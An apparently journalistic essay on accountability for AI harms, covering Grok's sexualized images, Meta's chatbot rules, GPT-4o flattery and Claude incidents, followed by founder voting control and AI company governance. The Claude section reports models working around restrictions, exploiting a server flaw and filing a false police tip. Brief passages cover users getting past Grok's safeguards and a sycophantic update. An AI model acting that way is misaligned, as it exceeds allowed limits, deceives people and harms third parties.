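The morning after Grok's antisemitic posts, Linda Yaccarino announced that she was stepping down as chief executive of X, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year. Her departure probably wasn't a penalty for the scandal, despite the timing. TheFly, citing a New York Times report, says she had discussed leaving with employees earlier that week, before the posts. The Wall Street Journal titled its article on her departure *Yaccarino's Break From Musk Was Months in the Making*. Advertisers had begun to return to X, but Musk wanted faster progress.

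Yaccarino gave no reason for stepping down. Michigan Public's *Linda Yaccarino steps down after a turbulent two years leading X* (2025) quotes her farewell post, in which she thanked Musk for entrusting her with the job. There is no sign that Musk or xAI blamed her for Grok, then or since.

If Linda Yaccarino had been blamed, she would have been a clear scapegoat. She ran X, the social network where Grok posted, not the team that wrote Grok's prompts. Even at X her authority was limited, since Musk continued to lead decisions and product development, according to The Irish Times' *Linda Yaccarino steps down as chief executive of X* (2025). The episode mainly shows the risk of inferring why an executive left from when they left. A study that counted chief executives who left within a week of a scandal would have included her, whatever her reason for leaving.

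### Sexualized images and the user xAI sued

In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin trace the flood of sexualized images that began in late December 2025 to decisions xAI made over most of a year, rather than to a single edit. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when labeling data so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, it had changed that rule and asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing content. It also released flirtatious companion characters with instructions to keep users talking. For most of the year, the team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people.

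Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. In December, xAI built its image-editing tool into X, where anyone with an account could use it. Users began replying to photographs of real women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

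Musk and xAI mostly blamed users. Musk wrote in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes cause unexpected behavior, and that the company would fix it at once. Grok's account had already posted that xAI had "identified lapses in safeguards," which places the fault with the company. When CNN asked xAI for comment, it received an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies."

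The claim about hacking fits only some of what happened. Asking a chatbot in public, in plain words, to put someone in a bikini hardly counts as hacking. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. If that is roughly right, the tool was doing what its makers had left it able to do, and they had months to notice.

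The evidence that Musk directed this is mixed but stronger than for the two edits of early 2025. The documented evidence is that he promoted Grok's "spicy mode," saying that such content had helped earlier technologies like VHS, and reposted images of himself and others in bikinis as the trend began. Two people reported that he championed a new measure of success, "user active seconds," in one meeting after another. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, cites one anonymous source who said Musk told staff in the weeks before the scandal that he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. A second source told Gold that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk.

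Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, makes a more direct allegation, that Musk often showed her messages telling xAI engineers to make Grok more "based," slang for unafraid to offend. St. Clair was a target of the images and was in a custody dispute with Musk, so she had reasons to be hostile, but she was also unusually well placed to observe him. Her account concerns Grok's general manner rather than the image tool. All of these people describe a founder who wanted fewer restrictions and more use, and who heard the objections, but none describes Musk ordering engineers to let Grok undress strangers. If the reporting is accurate, Musk is still answerable for the outcome, because he was asking for weaker safeguards.

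Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, three senior people who worked on safety and model behavior, announced around the time of the meeting Gold describes that they were leaving. They left before the images spread, so xAI cannot have been using their departures to assign blame. They may have left in protest, but the timing alone does not establish that.

More departures followed in early 2026, and by then half of xAI's founders had gone. Musk wrote that "unfortunately we had to part with some people" to speed up execution. This is the closest that he or xAI came to confirming dismissals, and he did not cite the harm Grok had done as a reason. Former employees told the press that colleagues had grown disillusioned with the sexual content and the lack of safety standards. The Decoder quotes an anonymous former employee as saying, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." People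 who leave a company seldom judge it fairly, but if this account is accurate, Musk rarely had to give an order for staff to follow his wishes.

In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf), the company alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get around Grok's safeguards and create explicit images of adults and children. xAI says he broke its terms of service and exposed it to legal risk and damage to its reputation. It is seeking damages and, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), a permanent court order against him.

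xAI has a real argument here. If the allegations are true, Harwood chose to make the images, could have stopped at any time and must have known they were illegal, so he is not a scapegoat for them. Nor is the company inventing the problem of malicious users. It says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

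But Harwood's guilt does not settle whether Grok's safeguards were adequate, and xAI was defending itself elsewhere against claims that it was responsible for what Grok produced. NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company* reports that xAI countersued St. Clair in January, alleging that she broke her user agreement by suing over the images in the wrong court. If Harwood's prompts were elaborate deceptions, they will support the company's view that a determined criminal defeated a reasonable system, but ordinary requests with a few words changed would weaken it. The wider scandal, which involved an estimated 3 million images, did not depend on him.

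### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

xAI has not published the internal messages that would show who asked for what. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a leaked document and a lawsuit have produced some.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which set out what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine but said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

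Calling the passages errors blames the text, or at most whoever drafted it. That explanation is hard to accept because several departments signed off on the rule, and an approval process exists to catch a drafter's mistakes. By the authority test, the approvers could have stopped this rule much more easily than an xAI engineer could have resisted Musk. Meta did not announce any dismissals over it. Outsiders do know which offices approved the rule, though, which is more than xAI has disclosed about any of Grok's instructions.

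The reported approvals do not include one by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. The evidence about him concerns a different decision and comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general brought against Meta. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages filed in the case. In one, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by "Mark." The attorney general alleges that Zuckerberg rejected safety staff's recommendations. Meta replied that the state had picked its documents selectively, and that the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots be kept away from younger users.

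The messages are real, but their evidence about Zuckerberg is secondhand. A manager who wants to end an argument may say that the boss has decided, even if he hasn't. The claim that Zuckerberg refused parental controls is therefore still an allegation, though it has better support than a critic's inference. Meta defended Zuckerberg by pointing to instructions he had given about what its chatbots could do with minors, so the company evidently accepts that he made such decisions personally.

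### Failures that nobody ordered

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows that an incident may not have an identifiable culprit. Nobody has produced evidence that an executive wanted the flattery. The one identifiable decision was to launch despite testers' misgivings, which OpenAI's account admits "was the wrong call." The account uses "we" throughout. The record shows that the company made the choice deliberately, but not who made it.

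Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also acknowledged on X that recent updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic. xAI's users got no such explanation from the top in February or May. OpenAI did not blame a junior employee or the people who had clicked the thumbs-up button, and it announced no dismissals. Still, someone with the authority to hold the update back knew that experienced testers were uneasy and went ahead. That person may have acted reasonably on good test results, but OpenAI used "we" instead of giving a name or job title, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the person was careful or careless.

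In Anthropic's case, the immediate actor was a model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on their own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact." It withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request.

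The best-known case happened on July 18, when Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model used the tip form to say it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions."

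Police learned of the tip on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable" but imposed no penalty. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also quotes their reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators." The police could check the company's account against their own records, whereas most of the other incidents had no such outside check.

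Anthropic attributes most of the behavior it found to what it calls "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. This describes some of the cases well but fits the police tip poorly because, by Anthropic's own account, Claude was not restricted from submitting forms. The main failure in that case lay with the people who let a model perform tasks of its own invention on live websites and who left form submission off the list of forbidden actions. They did not tell Claude to invent a witness and may not have foreseen that it would, but they could have prevented it. Anthropic has not named them or said who approved the test.

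Blaming the model is less unfair than blaming a user or a junior engineer, since a model has no job to lose and the company has to answer for its own product. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and it began modifying Claude's training. It is not yet clear whether the practice will stop. The false tip came before Anthropic's July 30 and September 9 reports of more serious cybersecurity incidents, so it does not show that the company ignored the lessons of those reports.

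### Where the blame fell

In the table, "decision-maker" means someone with authority to approve or stop the change. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that a founder or chief executive directed the change.

| Incident | Who or what the company blamed | Dismissal for the failure | Decision-maker named by the company | Evidence of direction from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores critical sources, February 2025 | An unnamed employee | None announced | No | None; xAI denied that Musk was involved |
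| Grok on "white genocide," May 2025 | An unnamed employee and a weak review process | Not disclosed | No | None beyond Musk's documented opinions |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Old code; Musk also cited manipulation by users | None announced; Yaccarino's exit probably unrelated | No | General aim documented, order for the prompt line alleged |
| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | Users, and lapses in safeguards | None announced for this reason | No | Pressure for fewer restrictions reported and alleged |
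| xAI's suit over abuse images, July 2026 | One named user | Does not apply | No | None specific to this case |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Erroneous passages in a document | None announced | No; Reuters reported which offices approved them | None for the rules; refusal of parental controls alleged |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | The company's own testing and launch decision | None announced | No | None |
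| Claude's actions on real websites, October 2026 | The model's "persistence" and gaps in its instructions | None announced | No | None |

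## How founders keep voting control, and what it changes

None of the companies in those incidents announced a penalty for its founder or chief executive. At Meta, and at SpaceX since it bought xAI, outside shareholders could not impose one because the founder has most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold those votes through dual-class shares, though neither owns most of his company. Such shares let a founder keep control until his stake becomes quite small.

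### Votes per share

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's equity, meaning its ownership as opposed to its votes. Each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then has *ks* votes for every 1 − *s* votes that other people have, so the founder's voting power is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If a founder's shares have *k* votes each and all other shares have one, the founder has a majority of the votes when their fraction of the equity, *s*, is greater than 1 / (*k* + 1). With one vote per share, a founder needs more than half the equity. With ten votes per share, just over 9.1 percent is enough, and with twenty, about 4.8 percent. A founder who keeps a quarter of the equity in ten-vote shares has 77 percent of the votes.

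The formula assumes that the founder owns all the high-vote shares and no ordinary shares. In practice, early investors and employees often have some high-vote shares, and founders often have some ordinary ones. Both lower the founder's voting power for a given amount of equity. If the founder has *b* of the company's *B* high-vote shares and *a* of its *A* ordinary shares, the founder's voting power is (*kb* + *a*) / (*kB* + *A*).

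### Why the figures for Musk differ

Reports published before SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 disagreed about how much of the vote Musk held. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported roughly 79 percent of the votes on about 42 percent of the equity. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported 85.1 percent. Neither figure matches the 88 percent he would have if his 42 percent were all in ten-vote shares and the remaining equity were in one-vote shares.

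SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, lists Musk as holding about 849 million Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 5.2 billion Class B shares, which carry ten. It also shows that other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the end of March, and those shares account for most of the gap between 88 and 79 percent.

The remaining disagreement concerns shares that Musk can vote but may never fully own. His Class B holding includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he keeps only if SpaceX meets its targets. To keep a billion of them, SpaceX must reach a series of market values and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The rest depend on market values and on building enormous data centers away from Earth. Musk also has options to buy another 350 million Class B shares, and US securities rules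 count those shares as his if he can exercise the options within 60 days.

The table applies the general formula to SpaceX's share counts. The second row uses counts from May 1 and the others use counts from March 31, which can change the voting figure by about a percentage point.

| What counts as Musk's | Share of equity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing, without restricted shares or options | 42.5% | 78.8% |
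| Before the listing, with both | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| After the listing, without restricted shares or options | 40.5% | 78.0% |
| After the listing, with restricted shares only | 46.4% | 82.4% |

The 79 percent figure therefore seems to leave out the restricted shares. Pairing 42 percent of the equity with 85 percent of the votes mixes two ways of counting. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, gives another figure, 83.6 percent after the listing, apparently based on a later share count.

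Musk can vote his restricted shares like any others, though he has not yet earned them. The higher voting figures are therefore the right ones for working out who can dismiss whom, and the lower equity figures are better for working out who bears a loss.

### Who can remove Musk

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Under the company's charter, removing him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman requires a majority of the Class B shares, and he has 91.6 percent of them. In May, the California state employees' pension fund and the financial controllers of New York City and New York State complained in a letter to SpaceX that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose these posts only by voting against himself (Tully, 2026, *‘It’s crazy’*).

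The Class B shares also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which means five on SpaceX's board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too. Class B holders can remove their five directors without giving a reason, and can do it by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Every director knows that if one of those five pressed for an inquiry into Grok, Musk could sign a document and remove them immediately, though he may never do so.

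Some companies' charters contain a sunset clause, which turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set period or event. SpaceX describes no end date for its high-vote Class B shares. A Class B share becomes an ordinary share when its owner sells it, but not when it passes to a relative or certain trusts. The right to elect most of the board lasts as long as any Class B share exists. Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, note that if Musk died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or the managers of his trusts. The prospectus does not name these heirs or managers.

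Bebchuk and Kastiel also warn that Musk could sell much of his stake without weakening his control. He needs more than half the Class B shares to choose and remove most of the board. Based on SpaceX's share counts, if the other holders kept their 477 million Class B shares, he would need only slightly more than that, or about 3.6 percent of all the shares after the listing. He would need about 12 percent of all the shares to choose the other three directors as well.

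If Musk sold every share he fully owns, his restricted shares alone would still give him about 73 percent of the remaining Class B votes, and he would still be the only person who could remove himself. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the offering.

### Meta and Alphabet

Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares, so the simple formula works well there. According to Meta's filings for its 2025 annual meeting, he held about 61 percent of the votes with a little under 14 percent of the equity. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but even if all of them supported such a proposal, it would get only about 39 percent of the votes.

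Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ordinary shares, ten-vote shares and a third class with no votes. In early 2025 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had about 52 percent of the votes, although their ten-vote shares made up only about 6 percent of the equity. That is less than the 9.1 percent that the formula requires, and it was possible because nearly half of Alphabet's shares were nonvoting. SpaceX's charter also allows for 10 billion nonvoting shares. The company had issued none at its listing, but it could use them to pay staff or buy other companies without diluting Musk's votes.

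The ten-vote shares at Meta and Alphabet have no fixed expiry date either. But control at Alphabet is looser, because neither founder has a majority alone and the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. Page and Brin could together replace the board that employs him. In the Chinese fraud cases, controllers became more willing to replace a chief executive once they stood to lose more by ignoring fraud. Something similar could happen at Alphabet, but at Meta and SpaceX the controller is also the chief executive and would have to dismiss himself.

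The structures founders use to keep voting control are getting more elaborate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's filing set up five classes of stock and offered the public only one. Anthropic also has a separate trust.

### What "controlled companies" may skip

Stock exchanges require listed companies to have some directors who are independent of management. Nasdaq, where SpaceX and Meta list their shares, relaxes these rules for a *controlled company*, in which one person or a group acting together has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors, or yearly reviews of those committees. It still needs a fully independent audit committee.

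The test depends on votes, so a founder can qualify the company while owning only a small part of its equity. Exchanges have some reason to relax the rules on independent directors. Those directors are supposed to protect shareholders from managers nobody is watching, and a shareholder with a large stake has both the motive and the power to watch them. This reasoning makes little sense when the large shareholder is also the manager.

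SpaceX uses the exemptions less than it could. Its board considers five of its eight directors independent, which would meet the ordinary rules' requirement for a majority. SpaceX plans for its committee on pay and nominations to evaluate Musk's pay and recommend directors. At another company, such a committee might reduce a chief executive's bonus after a scandal. But SpaceX's committee includes Antonio Gracias, who is not one of the five independent directors. He runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI subsidiaries under three agreements worth about $20.2 billion over their lifetimes.

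An independent committee would not change much by itself, since Musk could still replace its members. But it could ask why safety staff had trouble finding the right team at xAI and write down the answer for a court or regulator to read. Removing the committee's members would also attract attention. Using the exemption means losing these modest benefits.

### Who pays a company's fine

Suppose SpaceX pays a $100 million fine and its market value falls by the same amount. Shareholders bear the loss in proportion to their equity, regardless of their votes, so a founder with 42 percent of the equity loses $42 million. The other shareholders together lose $58 million, although they have only about a fifth of the votes.

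SpaceX has published estimates of its legal costs, but none for Grok alone. In its IPO filing, the company warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualized images. By August 2026 the amount was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The drop could mean that SpaceX had already paid some claims, or that it expected to lose less. The company's cases include privacy and patent disputes as well as those over the Grok images, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026).

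Even if the whole $530 million were for Grok, it would be only about 0.025 percent of SpaceX's market value, which was $2.13 trillion in August 2026 according to Google's stock page. Someone with $10,000 of SpaceX shares would lose about $2.50. Musk, whose 42 percent stake is worth nearly $900 billion, would lose about $223 million. The eventual cost could be much higher, because SpaceX sets money aside only for losses that it considers probable and can reasonably estimate.

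Fines are often tied to revenue, and SpaceX's revenue is tiny compared with its market value. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. SpaceX's 2025 revenue, including xAI's, was $18.67 billion. Six percent of that is about $1.1 billion, or 0.05 percent of SpaceX's market value.

Investors who bought shares at the listing also took on part of the cost of earlier decisions, such as those behind the sexualized images. SpaceX had disclosed the risk, which makes this less unfair because buyers could offer less for the shares. To the extent they did, the earlier shareholders, including Musk, bore the expected cost, and the new shareholders bear any cost beyond it.

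A large stake gives a founder a reason to avoid expensive harm. Suppose a change to Grok would please or otherwise benefit Musk but expose SpaceX to $100 million in expected legal costs. Thinking only of himself, he would want the change if it were worth more to him than $42 million, his share of the cost. If he had sold shares until he owned 3.6 percent, that threshold would be $3.6 million. A hired chief executive with 0.1 percent of the equity would bear only $100,000 of the cost, but a board could fire that person. A founder who cannot be fired is therefore restrained mainly by the stake, and only if the fine is large enough to notice.

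### Returns and accountability are different questions

Most research on dual-class companies is about whether they are good for investors. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examines American companies from the 1990s and early 2000s in which insiders had on average about two-thirds of the votes and 40 percent of the equity. At companies where the gap between the two was wider, chief executives received higher pay and more often made acquisitions that reduced the company's value. Investors also valued these companies' cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it.

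*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) tried to separate the effect of owning a company from the effect of controlling it. The researchers compiled a list of American dual-class companies, about 6 percent of all listed companies, and found that a company's value rose with insiders' share of the equity and fell with their share of the votes. Founders do not choose dual-class shares at random, so some other difference between companies could explain the result. The researchers therefore used characteristics that help predict dual-class status but should not affect value directly, such as whether a company bears a person's name. The estimates stayed about the same size but became less certain.

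*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compared dual-class companies that had listed in the United States since 1980 with similar single-class ones. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but the premium faded, and the companies tended to trade at a discount from about six to nine years after listing. The gap between the controllers' share of the votes and their share of the equity also tended to widen over time. Meta and Alphabet are long past the period in which the study found a premium, while SpaceX has just listed.

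Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has tracked American stock market listings for decades, finds that shares in dual-class technology companies have on average outperformed those in single-class ones after listing. This does not contradict the other studies, because a valuation compares a share's price with the company's assets or earnings, whereas a return measures how the price changes after someone buys. Investors who distrust a founder can pay less at the start and still do well. The extra votes may not have caused the success, since founders with the most promising companies are also the ones most able to insist on them.

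None of this measures accountability, since a founder can make shareholders rich without ever having to explain a decision to anyone. Ritter's figures are a good reason to buy shares in some founder-controlled companies, but they don't show whether a founder will answer for a chatbot's behavior. Masulis and his coauthors come close to measuring accountability because they studied high pay and bad acquisitions, which a board is supposed to stop. The comparison of chief executives' departures by Aran and colleagues addresses it more directly, but it included too few founders with a majority of the votes to settle the matter. Nobody has studied whether dual-class companies respond differently when their products hurt people who are not shareholders.

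### Whether control should last forever

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, law professors at Harvard and Tel Aviv, are the leading critics of dual-class shares that never expire. They accept that Musk may now be the best person to run SpaceX, but argue that a leader who is excellent at 54 may not be at 74 or 84. Sumner Redstone, who built the media company Viacom, kept control of it into his nineties, when he reportedly could no longer speak or write clearly.

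They also point out that a founder who increases a company's value may still take too much of that value. SpaceX's charter lets Musk direct business opportunities to his other companies, and his votes could help him get generous pay or favorable deals. He may also spend his time elsewhere, as he did while running Tesla, when he bought Twitter and worked for the American government. A founder who no longer suits the company has some reason to step aside, because the shares would rise. But public investors bear most of the losses from a poor leader, so a founder who enjoys being in charge may stay.

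Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that founders want control partly so that they can pursue plans that investors cannot yet assess, or that investors understand and think are wrong. Investors who could dismiss the founder might do so before the plan had time to work. If the plan succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their equity. Goshen and Hamdani accept that control also lets founders enrich themselves at investors' expense, but they would leave founders in control and rely on the courts to police self-dealing.

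This is a good defense of letting a founder build rockets that investors expect to fail. It weakens with time, because people can judge the founder's vision more by its results and need to take less of it on trust. The findings on company age fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument better, although investors cannot tell from an average discount after six to nine years when a particular founder should go.

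Both sides focus mainly on founders and investors. Investors can read the prospectus and decide not to buy. The women whose photographs Grok altered never agreed to share in Musk's vision, so their position has to be considered separately. Giving every share one vote would not give them a say. Outside shareholders might dislike the lawsuits, but they might also like a product that keeps people using it. Secure control protects a founder's reckless decisions, but it could also let a founder hold back a profitable model that seemed dangerous, against shareholders' wishes.

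The concern about time matters especially for a model's behavior. SpaceX acknowledges that Musk does not work there full time, and he also runs Tesla and is involved in several other businesses. This means he has a low chance of finding out what his staff are doing, which Aghion and Tirole call *E*. He can announce on social media what he wants Grok to say without having time to check how his staff achieve it.

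### Whether control makes it easier to place blame

A defender of founder control could say that it solves the problem of many hands. When thousands of shareholders own a company and none has a majority, directors can blame managers and managers can blame pressure from investors. At SpaceX everyone knows who is in charge. Musk cannot claim that the board forced a policy on him or that shareholders would have fired him for refusing it.

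This argument has some force, and in one respect it should worry founders more than it comforts them. If a harmful practice continues for months, a founder who could have ended it at any time, and whom nobody could overrule, has very little excuse, as long as that founder had a chance to learn about it. Musk, for instance, could have enlarged xAI's tiny safety team whenever he wanted.

Voting control is evidence that a founder could have ordered a change, but not that the founder did. Musk would have had the same votes whether he asked for the "white genocide" edit to Grok's prompt or learned about it from the news. People who assume that the founder directed everything may not look for the manager who gave the order.

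In the incidents, xAI and Meta, which had controlling founders at the time, were no readier to name a decision-maker than OpenAI and Anthropic. These are too few cases for a comparison, but if clear control naturally led to clear responsibility, it should have been easiest to see at xAI.

Knowing who is responsible also achieves little if nobody can act on it. At a company without a controlling shareholder, it may take months to work out which executive approved a bad prompt, but the board can then dismiss them. At SpaceX, the directors might identify Musk as responsible within an hour, but they would still need his votes to remove him.

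## Trusts and foundations placed above the founders

At Anthropic and OpenAI, directors can dismiss the chief executive without his votes. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. In principle, each company therefore has someone who could hold its chief executive accountable for a harmful change to a model. Of the two boards, only OpenAI's has tried to remove its chief executive, and he returned within days.

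### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, with five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but ordinarily no votes, and belongs mostly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Classes F, T and E have no economic rights and exist only to distribute power.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's only Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The share belongs to a separate company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how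 they vote."

This arrangement separates votes from ownership even more sharply than ordinary dual-class stock does. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. A founder who gives away 98 percent can still keep a say over the Class F vote. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10 percent of Anthropic. If each gave away 98 percent, they would own about 0.2 percent of the equity and still have 50.1 percent of the general votes.

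At that point a $100 million fine would cost the seven founders about $200,000 in total. They would also gain very little from a profitable model that hurt people, so giving the shares away removes much of the temptation to release one as well as much of the penalty.

No founder controls the share alone. Unlike Musk, who needs nobody's agreement, Dario Amodei needs three of the other six founders to agree with him. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60 percent of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the Class A holders, who include the founders themselves. With seven founders voting yes or no, a deadlock can happen only if somebody abstains, but six founders could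 also deadlock by tying.

The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. A hostile buyer of the company's stock could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into authoritarian or malicious hands. The arrangement would also slow shareholders who wanted to replace directors for tolerating a dangerous product.

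Class T is also a single share, and has no expiry date. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide who fills the other three seats. If the directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board.

### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

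The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic filed for its listing. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

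Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which, Stokel-Walker reports, raises questions about their independence. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Self-selection does at least mean that Dario Amodei cannot simply dismiss a trustee.

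The trust took a long time to gain its intended board majority, and then lost it. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced the majority on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May, another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had still not filled the seat in early October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

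That left six directors, of whom the trust had elected three. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board. If the six had split evenly over releasing a model, Dario Amodei would have decided, though presumably he could not have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal. The trust's majority lapsed because the trustees were slow to use their most important power, which is electing directors.

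Stockholders can also overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a mechanism that lets a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees. They call it a "kill switch," and Anthropic calls it a "failsafe." Anthropic had not published the mechanism's full terms in May, when Fried and Reiter wrote. In October, loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for overriding the trust without its consent, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was also unpublished.

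The listing made the founders central to any vote to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if they act with the employees. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can't remove the trust's constraint alone, and the employees' willingness to refuse them is one of the trust's main protections.

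The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump. It also chose the Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, who is lead independent director. But Anthropic has used its exemptions as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

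OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, under an agreement between the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and California's attorney general. Delaware's attorney general endorsed the new structure, according to The Fletcher School. The foundation owns 26 percent of the commercial company, but its power comes from its right to appoint and remove every director, which the agreement confirms.

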